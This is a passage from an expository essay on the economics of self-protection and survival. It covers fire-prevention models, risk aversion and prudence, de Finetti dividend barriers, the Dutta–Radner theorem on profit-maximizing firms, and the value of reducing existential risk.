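The date multiplies the whole exponent and has no effect on the best share. The agent maximizes g(1 − s) − h(s), which means raising the share until −h′(s) = g. With the exponential hazard this gives

s = ln(kh₀/g)/k,

or zero if kh₀ is less than g. For k = 5, h₀ = 5% and g = 3%, the best share is about 42%, compared with 80% for steady output. The initial hazard no longer cancels, as the next table shows for the same k and g.

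| Hazard without protection | Best share, steady output | Best share, compounding wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80% | 0% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% |
| 5% | 80% | 42% |
| 20% | 80% | 70% |

The two cases differ in how much the agent stands to lose relative to the cost of protecting it. With steady output, the best share satisfies −h′(s)V = Y, where Y is full-time output and V is everything the agent expects to produce. The agent compares the full-time output it gives up now with the reduction in risk multiplied by V. Each improvement in safety lengthens the workshop's life and so raises V, which makes the next improvement more worthwhile. At a share of 80%, V is worth 218 years of full-time output. With compounding, the agent risks its wealth and gives up growth on that same wealth. At a growth rate of 3%, the stake is always worth about 33 years of full-time growth, however safe the agent becomes.

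Cutting the hazard from 0.2% to 0.1% therefore doubles expected output in the steady case but adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the growth rate of expected wealth in the compounding case. A long horizon doesn't make the compounding agent any more careful. At its chosen share of 42%, the hazard is 0.6% a year, which leaves a 0.25% chance of lasting 1,000 years. A share of 80% would raise that chance to 40%, but a workshop that survived would have grown only about 400-fold, instead of 32 million-fold at a share of 42%, and expected wealth would be about 490 times smaller. The agent accepts almost certain ruin because that maximizes expected wealth, just as the gambler in the previous section staked everything to maximize expected money.

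This conclusion holds only if growth continues until the date that matters. The workshop might instead eventually fill its valley and then produce a steady output for a very long time. Slower growth now would then only delay reaching full size, while a fire would end all later output. An agent that doesn't discount the future and whose growth has a limit should therefore protect itself heavily even while it is still growing.

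Biologists study a version of the same problem. In the disposable soma theory, for many years a popular explanation of ageing, an organism divides limited resources between maintaining its body and reproducing. As *The hyperfunction theory* recounts, the best division leaves maintenance too low to prevent all damage. Reproduction also compounds, because offspring have offspring. *The Rarity of Survival to Old Age Does Not Drive the Evolution of Senescence* shows that natural selection would put less weight on later ages even if survival did not decline with age, because reproduction makes the population grow, and that adding a risk of death that is the same at every age leaves the strength of selection unchanged. Similarly, in the compounding model, adding a constant to h(s) does not move the peak of g(1 − s) − h(s).

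### Does disliking risk increase protection?

The agents above maximize an expected total. Economists have mostly studied someone who faces a single possible loss of money and may dislike risk. In the standard model, as Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, sets it out, a person with wealth w spends e on protection and then loses a further ℓ with probability p(e). The person chooses e to maximize

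p(e)·u(w − e − ℓ) + (1 − p(e))·u(w − e).

Someone who cares only about expected money should keep spending until −p′(e)·ℓ = 1, when the last pound spent reduces the expected loss by a pound. The condition for steady output, −h′(s)V = Y, has the same form, with V, the value of continued existence, in place of the loss ℓ.

A person who dislikes risk more will spend more on self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, but may not spend more on self-protection, which reduces the probability of a loss. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1984; published in a journal in 1985) showed the result for self-protection and became one of the most cited papers on the subject.

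In Peter's numerical example, a person has £200 and a 65% chance of losing £100. Paying £30 in advance cuts the chance to 35%.

| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| If the loss happens | £100 (65% chance) | £70 (35% chance) |
| If it does not | £200 (35% chance) | £170 (65% chance) |
| Average | £135 | £135 |
| Standard deviation | £48 | £48 |

Someone who cares only about the average is indifferent at a price of £30. A risk-averse person with logarithmic utility refuses that price and would pay no more than about £27.40. Crainich, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt explain in *The Value of Risk Reduction* that paying for protection makes the bad outcome worse if it happens anyway. Here, paying £30 leaves this person with £70 instead of £100 in the worst case, when each pound matters most to them.

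The balance changes when the loss is unlikely. Suppose that protection cuts the risk from 20% to 10%. It saves £10 on average, and the person with logarithmic utility would pay about £12.10 for it. They are now less likely to pay for protection and still suffer the loss. In 1999 Bruno Jullien, Bernard Salanié and François Salanié proved more generally that a more risk-averse person buys more self-protection than a less risk-averse one only if the level chosen by the less risk-averse person leaves the probability of loss below a threshold. The threshold depends on both people's preferences, which makes the result hard to test.

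In the 65% case, protection changes the shape of the risk but not its average or spread, so only the shape can explain the refusal. Without protection, the person usually has the lower amount and sometimes does better, whereas with it they usually have the higher amount and sometimes do much worse. Economists call an aversion to this change prudence, or downside risk aversion. A prudent person's utility function has a positive third derivative, and everyone with such a function refuses the protection in the table. Anyone whose utility function has a negative third derivative accepts it, even if they like risk.

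People may also refuse protection that saves money on average. Paying £29 to cut the risk of losing £100 from 90% to 60% saves £1 on average, but a person with £200 and logarithmic utility declines. *The Family of Alpha,[a,b] Stochastic Orders* (2019) gives conditions for such refusals, based on whether the spending raises the average squared loss, counting the cost of protection as part of the loss. In this example, that average rises by about 15%.

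George Sweeney and Randolph Beard proved in 1992 that for any two expected-utility maximizers with different preferences, each would spend more than the other on some form of protection. We therefore can't predict an agent's spending from its attitude to risk unless we also know how its protection works.

### Timing, other precautions and evidence

In much recent theory, people pay this year to reduce next year's risk. The payment lowers this year's consumption but does not make next year's bad outcome any worse. *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities* (2026) analyses a model of this kind in which utility can differ between states, such as health and illness. The person spends until spending a little more would take away as much utility now as it is expected to add later. Chi, Peter and Qi (2026), in *Disentangling risk and time for optimal prevention*, find that prudence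 increases prevention in a two-period model, the reverse of its effect in the table. But if people can also save, some prudent people choose the same amount of prevention as someone indifferent to risk.

Saving is an alternative to self-protection. Heinzel and Peter (2022) show in *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments* that saving adds to next year's consumption whether or not the loss happens, while self-protection narrows the spread of outcomes only if the loss probability is below one half. In their simulations, a person who becomes less sure of next year's income may save more and spend less on self-protection. Low spending on one form of protection is therefore weak evidence that an agent cares little about danger.

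Risks are also rarely separate. A worker who loses income may be ill at the same time. *Cross‐Prudence and Optimal Prevention* (Li, Peter and Zhou, 2026) shows that when financial and other misfortunes tend to come together, a risk-averse person may rationally spend less on prevention than would minimize expected costs. This can happen even when the loss probability is below one half, where risk aversion ordinarily favours protection. *Risk aversion, prudence and self-insurance-cum-protection* (Peter and Zhang, 2026) finds that prudence also lowers spending on precautions that reduce both the chance and the size of a loss, and that the effect of risk aversion again depends on a probability threshold.

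An organization may use a rule about acceptable risk instead of a utility function, and the rule it chooses can determine which kind of protection it buys. Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, compares two common measures for a possible loss without market insurance. Value-at-Risk at the 99% level is the loss that the organization has at most a 1% chance of exceeding. Under this measure, the organization should do nothing, spend only on reducing the size of the loss, or lower its probability to just below 1% and stop. Lowering the probability further doesn't change the measure, because a loss with a probability of 0.9% already counts as zero. Tail Value-at-Risk averages the losses in the worst 1% of cases, so lowering the probability further still reduces the measure, and combining both kinds of protection may be best. *Self-protection and self-insurance for general risk models via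 a BSDE approach* (2025) extends the choice between reducing a loss's probability and reducing its size to an agent that keeps adjusting its efforts over time, as the owner of a house on a flood plain might.

Evidence on behaviour partly supports the theory. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, measured the risk preferences of 658 children and adolescents at four German schools through choices between lotteries and certain payments, then asked about their everyday behaviour. An increase of one standard deviation in prudence went with 0.12 standard deviations less short-term prevention, as the single-period model predicts. Greater risk aversion went with more long-term prevention. Prudence had no detectable relation to long-term prevention, although the two-period models predict a positive one. The behaviour was self-reported and the associations are modest.

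*Insurance decisions under nonperformance risk and ambiguity* reports that laboratory experiments have found the same negative effect of prudence. It also describes an experiment in which participants protected themselves too little, whether the loss came immediately or later. The experimenters doubted that any version of expected utility could explain this, and suggested that people misjudge changes in probability.

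### Risk aversion when the loss is ruin

All of these losses leave the person with something, and the ambiguity that Dionne and Eeckhoudt found depends on that. A ruined agent has nothing whether or not it paid for protection, so paying can't make its worst outcome any worse. If the utility of ruin is zero, the agent maximizes (1 − p(e))·u(w − e), and at the best level of spending

−p′(e)/(1 − p(e)) = u′(w − e)/u(w − e).

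The right side is the proportional loss of utility from spending another pound. Making the utility function more concave, while keeping the utility of ruin at zero, lowers this proportional loss at every level of wealth. The more risk-averse agent therefore spends at least as much on protection, with no threshold or condition on prudence. Peter describes a model with the same structure, in which a person hires a lawyer who is paid only if the case succeeds.

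Suppose the person with £200 now faces a 65% chance of losing everything and can cut it to 35%. Someone who values only expected money would pay up to £92. Someone whose utility is the square root of wealth would pay up to £142. Even a person who likes risk, with utility equal to the square of wealth, would pay up to £53.

The same ordering holds when the danger recurs. If an agent adds up the utility of each period's output without discounting, and ε is 0.25, the best protection share is 33% with square-root utility, 20% when utility is proportional to output, and 11% when utility is the square of output.

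## Would a profit-maximizing firm make its own survival certain?

A firm can protect itself by keeping cash to cover its losses. Fire prevention uses up hours every week, but cash in reserve remains until a loss occurs. The owners have to wait for that cash, though, and may never get it, because a bad year could wipe it out. Taking money out makes ruin more likely.

Actuaries traditionally asked how likely an insurer was to run out of money. A company that cared only about lowering this probability would never pay its owners anything, and if it survived, its reserve would grow without limit. In 1957 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed that a company should instead maximize the expected discounted dividends it pays before ruin. He solved the problem for a company that gains or loses one unit in each period, as *Optimal Dividends in the Dual Model with Diffusion* recounts. Under the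 best policy, the company pays nothing while its reserve is below a fixed barrier, b*, and pays out any excess above it. *Outrunning the Omega Clock* (2026) restates the result for a reserve that changes continuously, where the company pays just enough to stop the reserve from rising past b*.

### Why the reserve stops at b*

Suppose a firm earns £1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of £1 million. Its cumulative earnings follow Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose movements over separate intervals are independent, so it loses money in about one year in six. The firm keeps a reserve that earns no interest, and it closes for good if the reserve reaches zero. *Optimal Dividends* (2004) gives explicit formulas for the dividends and the time of ruin in this kind of model.

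Let V(x) be the expected discounted value of all future dividends when the reserve is x, in millions of pounds. An extra pound in the reserve is worth £V′(x). A pound paid out is worth £1, so the firm should keep the pound if V′(x) is above 1 and pay it out otherwise. At a discount rate of 5%, an extra pound is worth about £35 to a firm with almost no reserve, because it may save the whole business. It is worth £5.30 when the reserve is £1 million, £1.48 at £2 million and £1.02 at £3 million. Its value falls to £1 at about £3.6 million, where the firm should stop adding to the reserve.

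To find b*, note that while the firm pays nothing, V has to satisfy

½V″ + V′ = ρV.

The left side is the average rate at which the firm's value rises, with V″ accounting for the fluctuations in earnings, and the right side is the return that its owners require. The solutions are combinations of e^(r₁x) and e^(r₂x), where r₁ and r₂ are the positive and negative roots of r²/2 + r − ρ = 0. A firm with no reserve is worth nothing, so V is proportional to e^(r₁x) − e^(r₂x). At the best barrier V″ is zero, which gives

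b* = 2 ln(|r₂|/r₁)/(r₁ − r₂).

At ρ = 5% the roots are 0.0488 and −2.0488, and b* is 3.56.

### Dutta and Radner's theorem

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, proved that a profit-maximizing firm is certain to fail. In their model, an entrepreneur chooses how much money to withdraw from the firm and how to run it. Each way of running it has an average rate of earnings and a variance, and which ways are available may depend on the firm's capital. The firm fails when its capital reaches zero.

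Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected discounted sum of withdrawals, not earnings. An entrepreneur who maximized discounted earnings would never withdraw anything, because withdrawals shorten the firm's life and add nothing to its earnings. Investors would then get nothing back, so Dutta and Radner considered that definition of profit unacceptable.

The profit-maximizing policy again has a barrier, b*, which makes failure certain. The firm's capital never rises above b*, and each time it reaches b*, a run of losses could take it to zero before it returns. The chance of this doesn't shrink as the firm gets older, so the firm is certain to fail eventually. Dutta and Radner also proved that the expected time to failure is finite, whatever capital the firm starts with.

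The entrepreneur's attitude to risk changes with the firm's capital. Suppose the firm in the example could switch to a riskier business that earns £1.2 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of £2 million. When capital is near zero, the entrepreneur does best to choose the business with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance, which is 1 for the steady business and 0.3 for the riskier one. An entrepreneur who wanted only to survive would choose the same way and withdraw nothing. When capital is near b*, the best choice is the business with the highest average earnings, so the firm switches to the riskier one. Under some further conditions, the average and variance of the chosen business's earnings both rise steadily with the firm's capital.

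The owners in this model are indifferent to risk. They are cautious near zero only because they could lose a valuable business, although a firm whose lenders bear its losses may gamble there instead. The model's firm might therefore appear to value only survival during a crisis and not to care about it at all in good years.

### How long the firm lasts

The expected life of the firm in the example, starting from a full reserve, is

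(e^(2b*) − 1)/2 − b*.

This comes to 618 years at a discount rate of 5%. The next table gives the results for more and less patient owners. Its last column is the reserve times the discount rate, which is the yearly cost to the owners of leaving the money in the firm.

| Discount rate | Reserve b* | Expected life | Yearly cost of the reserve, as a share of average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £2.1 million | 30 years | 42% |
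| 5% | £3.6 million | 620 years | 18% |
| 0.5% | £6.0 million | 76,000 years | 3% |
| 0.05% | £8.3 million | 7.9 million years | 0.4% |

When ρ is small, the reserve b* is close to ln(2/ρ) and the firm's expected life is close to 2/ρ². If the owners become ten times as patient, so that ρ falls to a tenth of its value, the reserve rises by only about £2.3 million, but the firm's expected life becomes about a hundred times as long.

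The last column, the closest equivalent here to a protection share, falls as the owners become more patient, whereas under the steady-hazard rule the share rises with patience. This is because a firm buys its reserve once and keeps it until it needs it, and each additional pound multiplies the firm's expected life by a constant factor. A very patient firm can therefore make itself extremely safe while giving up almost none of its income.

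Risk lowers the firm's value by 15% at a discount rate of 5%, but by only 3% at 0.5%. At b*, V′ is 1 and V″ is zero, so the equation for V gives V(b*) = 1/ρ, or £20 million at 5%. A firm with the same average earnings and no risk could pay out its reserve immediately and would be worth £23.6 million.

The problem has no useful answer when the discount rate is exactly zero. Many policies then have infinite expected total dividends, so maximizing the total can't rank them.

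### Policies that can survive forever

A firm that always pays out less than it earns on average has a chance of never failing. If it withdraws w a year from average earnings of m, with variance s, its probability of surviving forever from a reserve of y is

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s).

For example, if the firm starts with £3.6 million and pays out £900,000 a year, it has about a 51% chance of lasting forever. Its reserve tends to grow by £100,000 a year, so if the firm survives its early years, each later run of losses is less likely to exhaust the reserve. But its dividends are worth only £14.1 million at a discount rate of 5%, compared with £20 million under the best policy.

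Dutta and Radner describe a better way to combine dividends with survival. The firm copies the profit maximizer's withdrawals but keeps a fixed fraction of each in reserve. When the maximizer would have failed, the firm still has that reserve, and from then on it pays dividends at a steady rate below its average earnings.

In the 5% example, the maximizer pays out an average of £622 million before it fails. A firm that sets aside 1% of each dividend has therefore saved an average of £6.2 million by that point. If it then pays £500,000 a year, its overall chance of never failing is about 86%. Setting aside 10% raises that chance to 98%. At a discount rate of 0.5%, setting aside just 0.1% gives a chance of about 99%.

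The owners lose at most the fraction kept back, so an 86% chance of surviving forever costs them no more than 1% of the firm's value. A strict profit maximizer still wouldn't pay this, because the extra centuries of dividends arrive so late that, at a discount rate of 5%, they are worth less than the 1%. But an entrepreneur who cared even slightly about survival for its own sake might pay it, and would behave very differently over the long run.

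People do seem to care about survival in this way. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (Oprea, 2014), participants managed a cash account that moved up or down five times a second, slightly more often up. They chose how much cash to keep, and the computer paid them anything above that level. Each round ended at a random time and wiped out the remaining cash, so they had a reason not to delay taking money out. Participants moved decisively towards the most profitable reserve when it also gave a high chance of survival, but when profit and survival conflicted, they persistently kept more cash than was most profitable.

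Ordinary risk aversion can't explain this. Oprea calculates in the paper's supplement that a risk-averse participant should have left less cash in the account, and an extremely risk-averse one should have withdrawn everything at once. Risk aversion favours protection when ruin leaves a person with nothing, but Oprea's participants kept whatever they had already withdrawn, so only the money still in the account was at risk.

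### What the theorem depends on

The theorem depends on decreasing returns, meaning extra capital adds less and less to earnings. Dutta and Radner assume that another pound of capital never raises the best available average earnings by as much as the discount rate. If it did, owners would gain by reinvesting instead of withdrawing, and the firm's capital could grow without limit. They also assume that every way of running the business carries some risk, since a firm with safe earnings need not fail.

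The firm must also be unable to get new money cheaply. If a rescue is always available, an empty reserve is only a costly interruption, not ruin. At a discount rate of 5%, putting £3.6 million into the empty firm would create a business worth £20 million. Its owners should therefore rescue it unless legal fees and other costs exceed £16.4 million, which is more than sixteen years' average earnings. At a rate of 0.5%, they should pay up to £194 million.

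Dutta and Radner reply that each rescue may cost more than the last, until closing the firm is cheaper. They also suggest that investors who can't observe how well an entrepreneur is working may dismiss one whose losses grow large enough. Both explanations are plausible, but they limit the theorem to firms that have lost their investors' confidence, rather than every firm that runs out of cash. *Optimal Dividends and Proactive Capital Injection over a Finite Horizon* (2026) studies firms that can raise new capital before they run out of cash, and must weigh paying dividends now against the cost of raising that capital.

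A fixed barrier isn't always the best policy. If losses can arrive in sudden jumps, as an insurer's do after a storm, it may be best to pay dividends when reserves are in some ranges and save when they are in others. Loeffen's *On optimality of the barrier strategy in de Finetti’s dividend problem* gives conditions under which a single barrier is still best. If the firm must close on a known date, the barrier moves as that date approaches.

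### Which firms does competition leave alive?

Economists have often defended the assumption that firms maximize profits on the grounds that competition removes those that don't. Milton Friedman made the best-known version in 1953. Dutta and Radner concluded instead that, after a long enough time, nearly all surviving firms will be ones that did not maximize profits.

Their argument requires investors to fund some of these other firms. Suppose investors demand payments worth £1.20 for every pound they put in, and an unusually productive firm could pay £1.50. Its entrepreneur can keep back up to a fifth of that and still attract investment. This freedom disappears if anyone can immediately copy the most productive business, because investors would then fund only the copies that maximized profits. A takeover could also end it, since a firm that piles up cash is an attractive target.

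If new firms enter every year, the number of profit maximizers levels off at the number entering each year multiplied by their expected life, while the number of firms that will never fail keeps growing. Suppose 100 maximizers with full reserves and one permanent survivor enter each year. At a discount rate of 5%, the number of maximizers levels off at about 61,800, and the permanent survivors take about 62,000 years to outnumber them. At a discount rate of 0.5%, this takes 7.6 million years. Real industries rarely stay the same for even a century, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that most firms operating today put survival ahead of profit.

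*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) found that competition favours profit maximizers when firms grow only by reinvesting their earnings. In its model, output is proportional to investment and there are no random shocks. Suppose two firms start with equal capital and reinvest the same fraction of their revenue, but one earns 10% on its investment and the other earns 9%. After 500 periods, the second firm has only about 1% as much capital as the first. The first firm needs no reserve because it can't have a run of bad luck.

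Even in this model, a less profitable firm can win if its owner is patient enough to reinvest a larger share of its revenue. If the owner of the 10% firm reinvests 95% of revenue and the owner of the 9% firm reinvests 97%, the first firm's capital grows by 4.5% a period and the second's by 5.7%. Blume and Easley also found that when outside investment is possible, unprofitable firms can survive indefinitely if investors with mistaken beliefs keep funding them.

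Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, modeled firms that don't try to maximize anything and reached a conclusion closer to Friedman's. Each firm picks its output at random when it enters the market, and it exits if its accumulated profits become negative. When firms are small and entry is cheap, the long-run survivors are those that happened to choose the profit-maximizing output and also have the best technology and market conditions. But these firms keep all their profits as a reserve and never pay dividends, so they avoid the withdrawals that eventually ruin Dutta and Radner's maximizers.

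The results are therefore compatible. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains that Dutta and Radner's result concerns firms with uncertain earnings. In their 2002 paper, Blume and Easley conjectured that under uncertainty competition would favour firms with the highest expected logarithm of revenue, a criterion close to Kelly's rule for gamblers.

The answer may also depend on whether one counts firms or wealth. Dutta and Radner mention a model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive eventually make up most of the population, but the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth.

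### Making early ruin costly

An owner who wants both income and safety can maximize dividends subject to a limit on ruin. *Optimal dividend payment under time of ruin contraint* (2014) constrains when ruin happens, while Hipp (2020), in *Optimal Dividend Payment in De Finetti Models*, caps the probability that the firm is ever ruined. Any cap below 100% rules out a fixed barrier, but a cap can cost little. In the example above, a firm could meet a cap of 14% by keeping back 1% of its dividends.

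Gerber, Lin and Yang subtract a penalty from the firm's payoff when ruin occurs. The firm discounts this penalty like any other payment, so it gains by postponing ruin even if it can't avoid it. *Time-inconsistent view on a dividend problem with penalty* (2021) considers a ruin penalty that can make today's best plan no longer look best later, and derives a policy the firm would have no reason to abandon.

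With a fixed penalty, the firm in the example still uses a barrier but sets it higher. At a discount rate of 5%, a penalty of £20 million, equal to the value of the firm with a full reserve, raises the reserve from £3.6 million to £3.9 million and roughly doubles the firm's expected life, to about 1,320 years. A penalty of £1 billion raises the reserve to £5.6 million and the expected life to about 34,000 years. Ruin remains certain in both cases, because no finite penalty makes it worthwhile to let the reserve grow forever.

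## How do discounting and unremovable risk change the share?

A furniture maker who doesn't discount the future, and whose fire prevention lowers the hazard exponentially, should spend 80% of the week on it. Even slight impatience changes that figure a great deal. With the hazard from that example, h = 5% · exp(−5s), the condition for the best share simplifies to

h(s) · (4 − 5s) = ρ.

At ρ = 0 the bracket has to be zero, which gives the 80%. The table shows the best share at higher discount rates. Its last column is for the workshop with a constant elasticity of 0.25 and a hazard of 1% at a share of 20%.

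| Discount rate | Best share | Hazard that remains | Value compared with no protection | Best share at constant elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.09% | 10.9 times | 20% |
| 0.1% | 68% | 0.17% | 6.1 times | 19% |
| 1% | 44% | 0.56% | 2.2 times | 12% |
| 5% | 21% | 1.7% | 1.2 times | 5% |
| 20% | 0% | 5% | the same | 2% |

A discount rate as low as 0.1% matters because a patient furniture maker becomes so safe. At a share of 80%, the remaining hazard is 0.09% a year, so a discount rate of 0.1% reduces the value of the distant future faster than the risk of fire does, and sweeping can't lower the discount rate. At the UK government's standard rate of 3.5%, the best share would be 27%.

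At a discount rate of 20%, the furniture maker should stop protecting the workshop. Spending the first 1% of the week on protection lowers the hazard from 5% to about 4.75%. Because the hazard and the discount rate add up to 25%, this reduction raises the value of the future by about 1%, but the time spent on protection costs 1% of output. Under constant elasticity, the best share is never zero, because the first few minutes of protection are extremely effective.

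Discounting also makes the best share depend on the initial danger. Without discounting, the best share was 80% at any level of danger. At a discount rate of 1%, the best share is 11% if the unprotected hazard is 0.5%, 44% if it is 5%, and 60% if it is 20%.

### Risks that no spending can lower

Suppose the workshop stands below an old dam that has a 1% chance of bursting in any year. A flood would destroy the workshop as completely as a fire, and the furniture maker can do nothing about it. Writing u for this unremovable risk and h(s) for the risk of fire, the quantity to maximize is

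V(s) = (1 − s)Y/(ρ + u + h(s)).

The discount rate and the unremovable risk affect the share only through their sum, so the table works for both. A furniture maker with a discount rate of zero and a 1% chance of a flood from the dam should spend 44% of the week on fire prevention, the same share as with no dam and a 1% discount rate. With both the 1% flood risk and the 1% discount rate, the share falls to 35%.

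More danger can therefore raise or lower the best share, depending on whether the agent can reduce that danger. With the dam in place, a fourfold rise in the fire hazard raises the share from 44% to 60%, but a rise in the flood risk from 1% to 5% lowers it to 21%. If the authorities repaired the dam, a furniture maker who doesn't discount should spend nearly twice as much time preventing fires, even though fires would be no more likely. An observer who sees a workshop owner spend a fifth of the week on fire prevention can't tell whether the owner is impatient or expects the dam to burst.

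### Protection that lasts

Sweeping up shavings lowers the risk of fire for a day or so, but replacing a thatched roof with slate lowers it for good. Removing a hazard h permanently raises the value of a steady output y from y/(ρ + h) to y/ρ, which is a gain of

y · h/(ρ(ρ + h)).

Removing the hazard for one year is worth about y · h/(ρ + h). Removing it permanently is worth 1/ρ times as much, because the same benefit recurs every year. The next table gives both values for a workshop that makes 100 chairs a year and faces a 1% hazard.

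| Discount rate | No hazard for one year | No hazard ever again |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 chairs | 333 chairs |
| 1% | 50 chairs | 5,000 chairs |
| 0.1% | 91 chairs | 91,000 chairs |
| 0.01% | 99 chairs | 990,000 chairs |
| 0 | 100 chairs | no limit |

However patient the furniture maker is, a year of perfect safety is never worth more than one year's output, because the workshop ends the year with the same hazard and the same expected future as it had at the start.

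The permanent gain grows without limit as ρ approaches zero, but only if no other risk remains. If an unremovable risk u remains, it is added to ρ, and the gain becomes y · h/((ρ + u)(ρ + u + h)). For the patient furniture maker below the dam, permanently ending a 1% fire hazard is worth 5,000 chairs, or fifty years' output.

Sweeping is also temporary protection, but the share of 80% is consistent with these figures because it assumes that the furniture maker will keep sweeping in later years. This year's safety is worth more if the workshop it preserves will also be safe next year. Suppose a careless heir takes over in January and lets the hazard return to 5%. The workshop's expected output from then on is 2,000 chairs instead of 21,800, and the best share this year is only 32%, even with no discounting. An agent therefore has less reason to protect itself now if it can't rely on its successors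 to protect themselves.

### The value of one safer century

Generations are in roughly this position towards one another, and philosophers have applied the same arithmetic to human survival. Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that even tiny reductions in the risk of extinction are enormously valuable. If Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, the future holds about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

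Another model gives a much smaller answer. The philosopher Toby Ord introduced it in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) and concluded that the value was "large, but not overwhelming". Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, developed it further. (Bibliographies also list Sittler's paper under the name Adamczewski, and so philosophers refer to the Ord–Adamczewski model.) Each century that humanity survives has a value v, each century carries a risk r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is

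v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

This is the steady-output formula, except that the risk comes before the reward. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% per century, it is worth 999.

David Thorstad, a philosopher, used the model in *High risk, low reward* (2023) to ask what a safer century is worth. Suppose people now alive can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, but can't affect later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival brings this century's value plus everything that may follow, which comes to v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The gain is therefore

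fr · v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, there is more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel. Removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of human life, just as a year of perfect safety was worth one year of chairs.

Reducing risk looks even more valuable in a low-risk world if one measures the reduction in percentage points instead of as a fraction of the risk. Taking 0.1 points off the risk is worth v/200 when the risk is 20% and v/2 when it is 0.2%. Sittler doubts that this is the right comparison, because the last few points of risk are probably much harder to remove than the first. Thorstad points out that, on either measure, a high estimate of the risk doesn't strengthen the case for reducing it. Yet many people who consider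 reducing extinction risk overwhelmingly important also put the risk this century at around one in six.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) traces Bostrom's much larger figure to a confusion between cumulative risk and risk per century. Bostrom's calculation needs a change in cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at any time in the next billion years. To have even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep its risk in every century below about two in a million. So a reduction in cumulative risk that looks negligible may require people to make ten million successive centuries almost perfectly safe.

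The assumption that every century is equally valuable is easy to relax. If later centuries are better or more populous, the future is worth more, but the extra value lies further away and is more exposed to accumulated risk. The table gives Thorstad's values for a 10% cut in this century's risk.

| Value of the n-th century from now | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
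| v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| n · v | 0.5v | 50v |
| n² · v | 4.5v | about 50,000v |
| n³ · v | 60.5v | about 75 million v |

A civilization that spreads through space in all directions at a constant speed would grow in proportion to n³. Slower growth leaves the value modest as long as the risk stays at 20%. But Sittler shows that if population grows exponentially at a rate that exactly offsets the risk, every future century adds the same expected number of people, and the total has no limit. At a risk of 10% per century, growth of only 11% per century would be enough. Humanity has recently grown much faster than that, but physics rules out growing exponentially forever.

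Longer-lasting protection helps less than one might expect. Eliminating all risk for the next N centuries is worth N centuries. Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century from now on is worth

(f/(1 − f)) · (v/r),

which at a risk of 20% comes to 0.56 centuries for a cut of 10% and 45 centuries for a cut of 90%. Only as f approaches 1 does the value grow without limit, as it did for the workshop when neither discounting nor any other risk remained. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* extended the model to 20 combinations of risk and growth and found a finite value in all of them. It identified the duration of protection as one of the most important variables, and one for which there is little evidence.

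Unremovable risk also has a large effect here. Thorstad re-examined a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion on defences against biological catastrophes. They assumed that the money would permanently cut that risk by 1%, and that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. If biological catastrophes pose a risk of 2% per century, each year of life saved costs about 13 cents. But if the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, few of those million years will happen, and the cost rises to $50. If the spending protects only the present century, it rises to $250. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100. The defences might still be worth buying, but they no longer look hundreds of times better than those charities.

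### If the danger will soon pass

These results depend on the risk staying roughly constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilization enters a "time of perils" when it develops technology powerful enough to destroy itself, and becomes much safer if it learns to control that technology. If he is right, surviving this century is worth far more than in the basic model, because a long and safe future might follow.

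Thorstad works this out for a risk r that lasts N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f · r(1 − r)^(N−1) · V_safe,

where V_safe is the expected value of the future once the danger has passed. The first term is never more than one century. In the second, f · r is the extra chance of surviving this century and (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones. The table shows the value of a 10% cut when the current risk is 20%, in units of v.

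| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing the risk has great value only if the danger is short and the later safety is nearly complete. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. It makes sense for the first person to give up a great deal for safety. The second will almost certainly die before the year is out, and so might as well enjoy the time left.

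A higher current risk can now strengthen the case for reducing it, which it never did under constant risk. The second term in the formula is largest when r equals 1/N. The value of a given fractional cut therefore peaks when the risk is about 50% per century if there are two dangerous centuries, and about 10% if there are ten.

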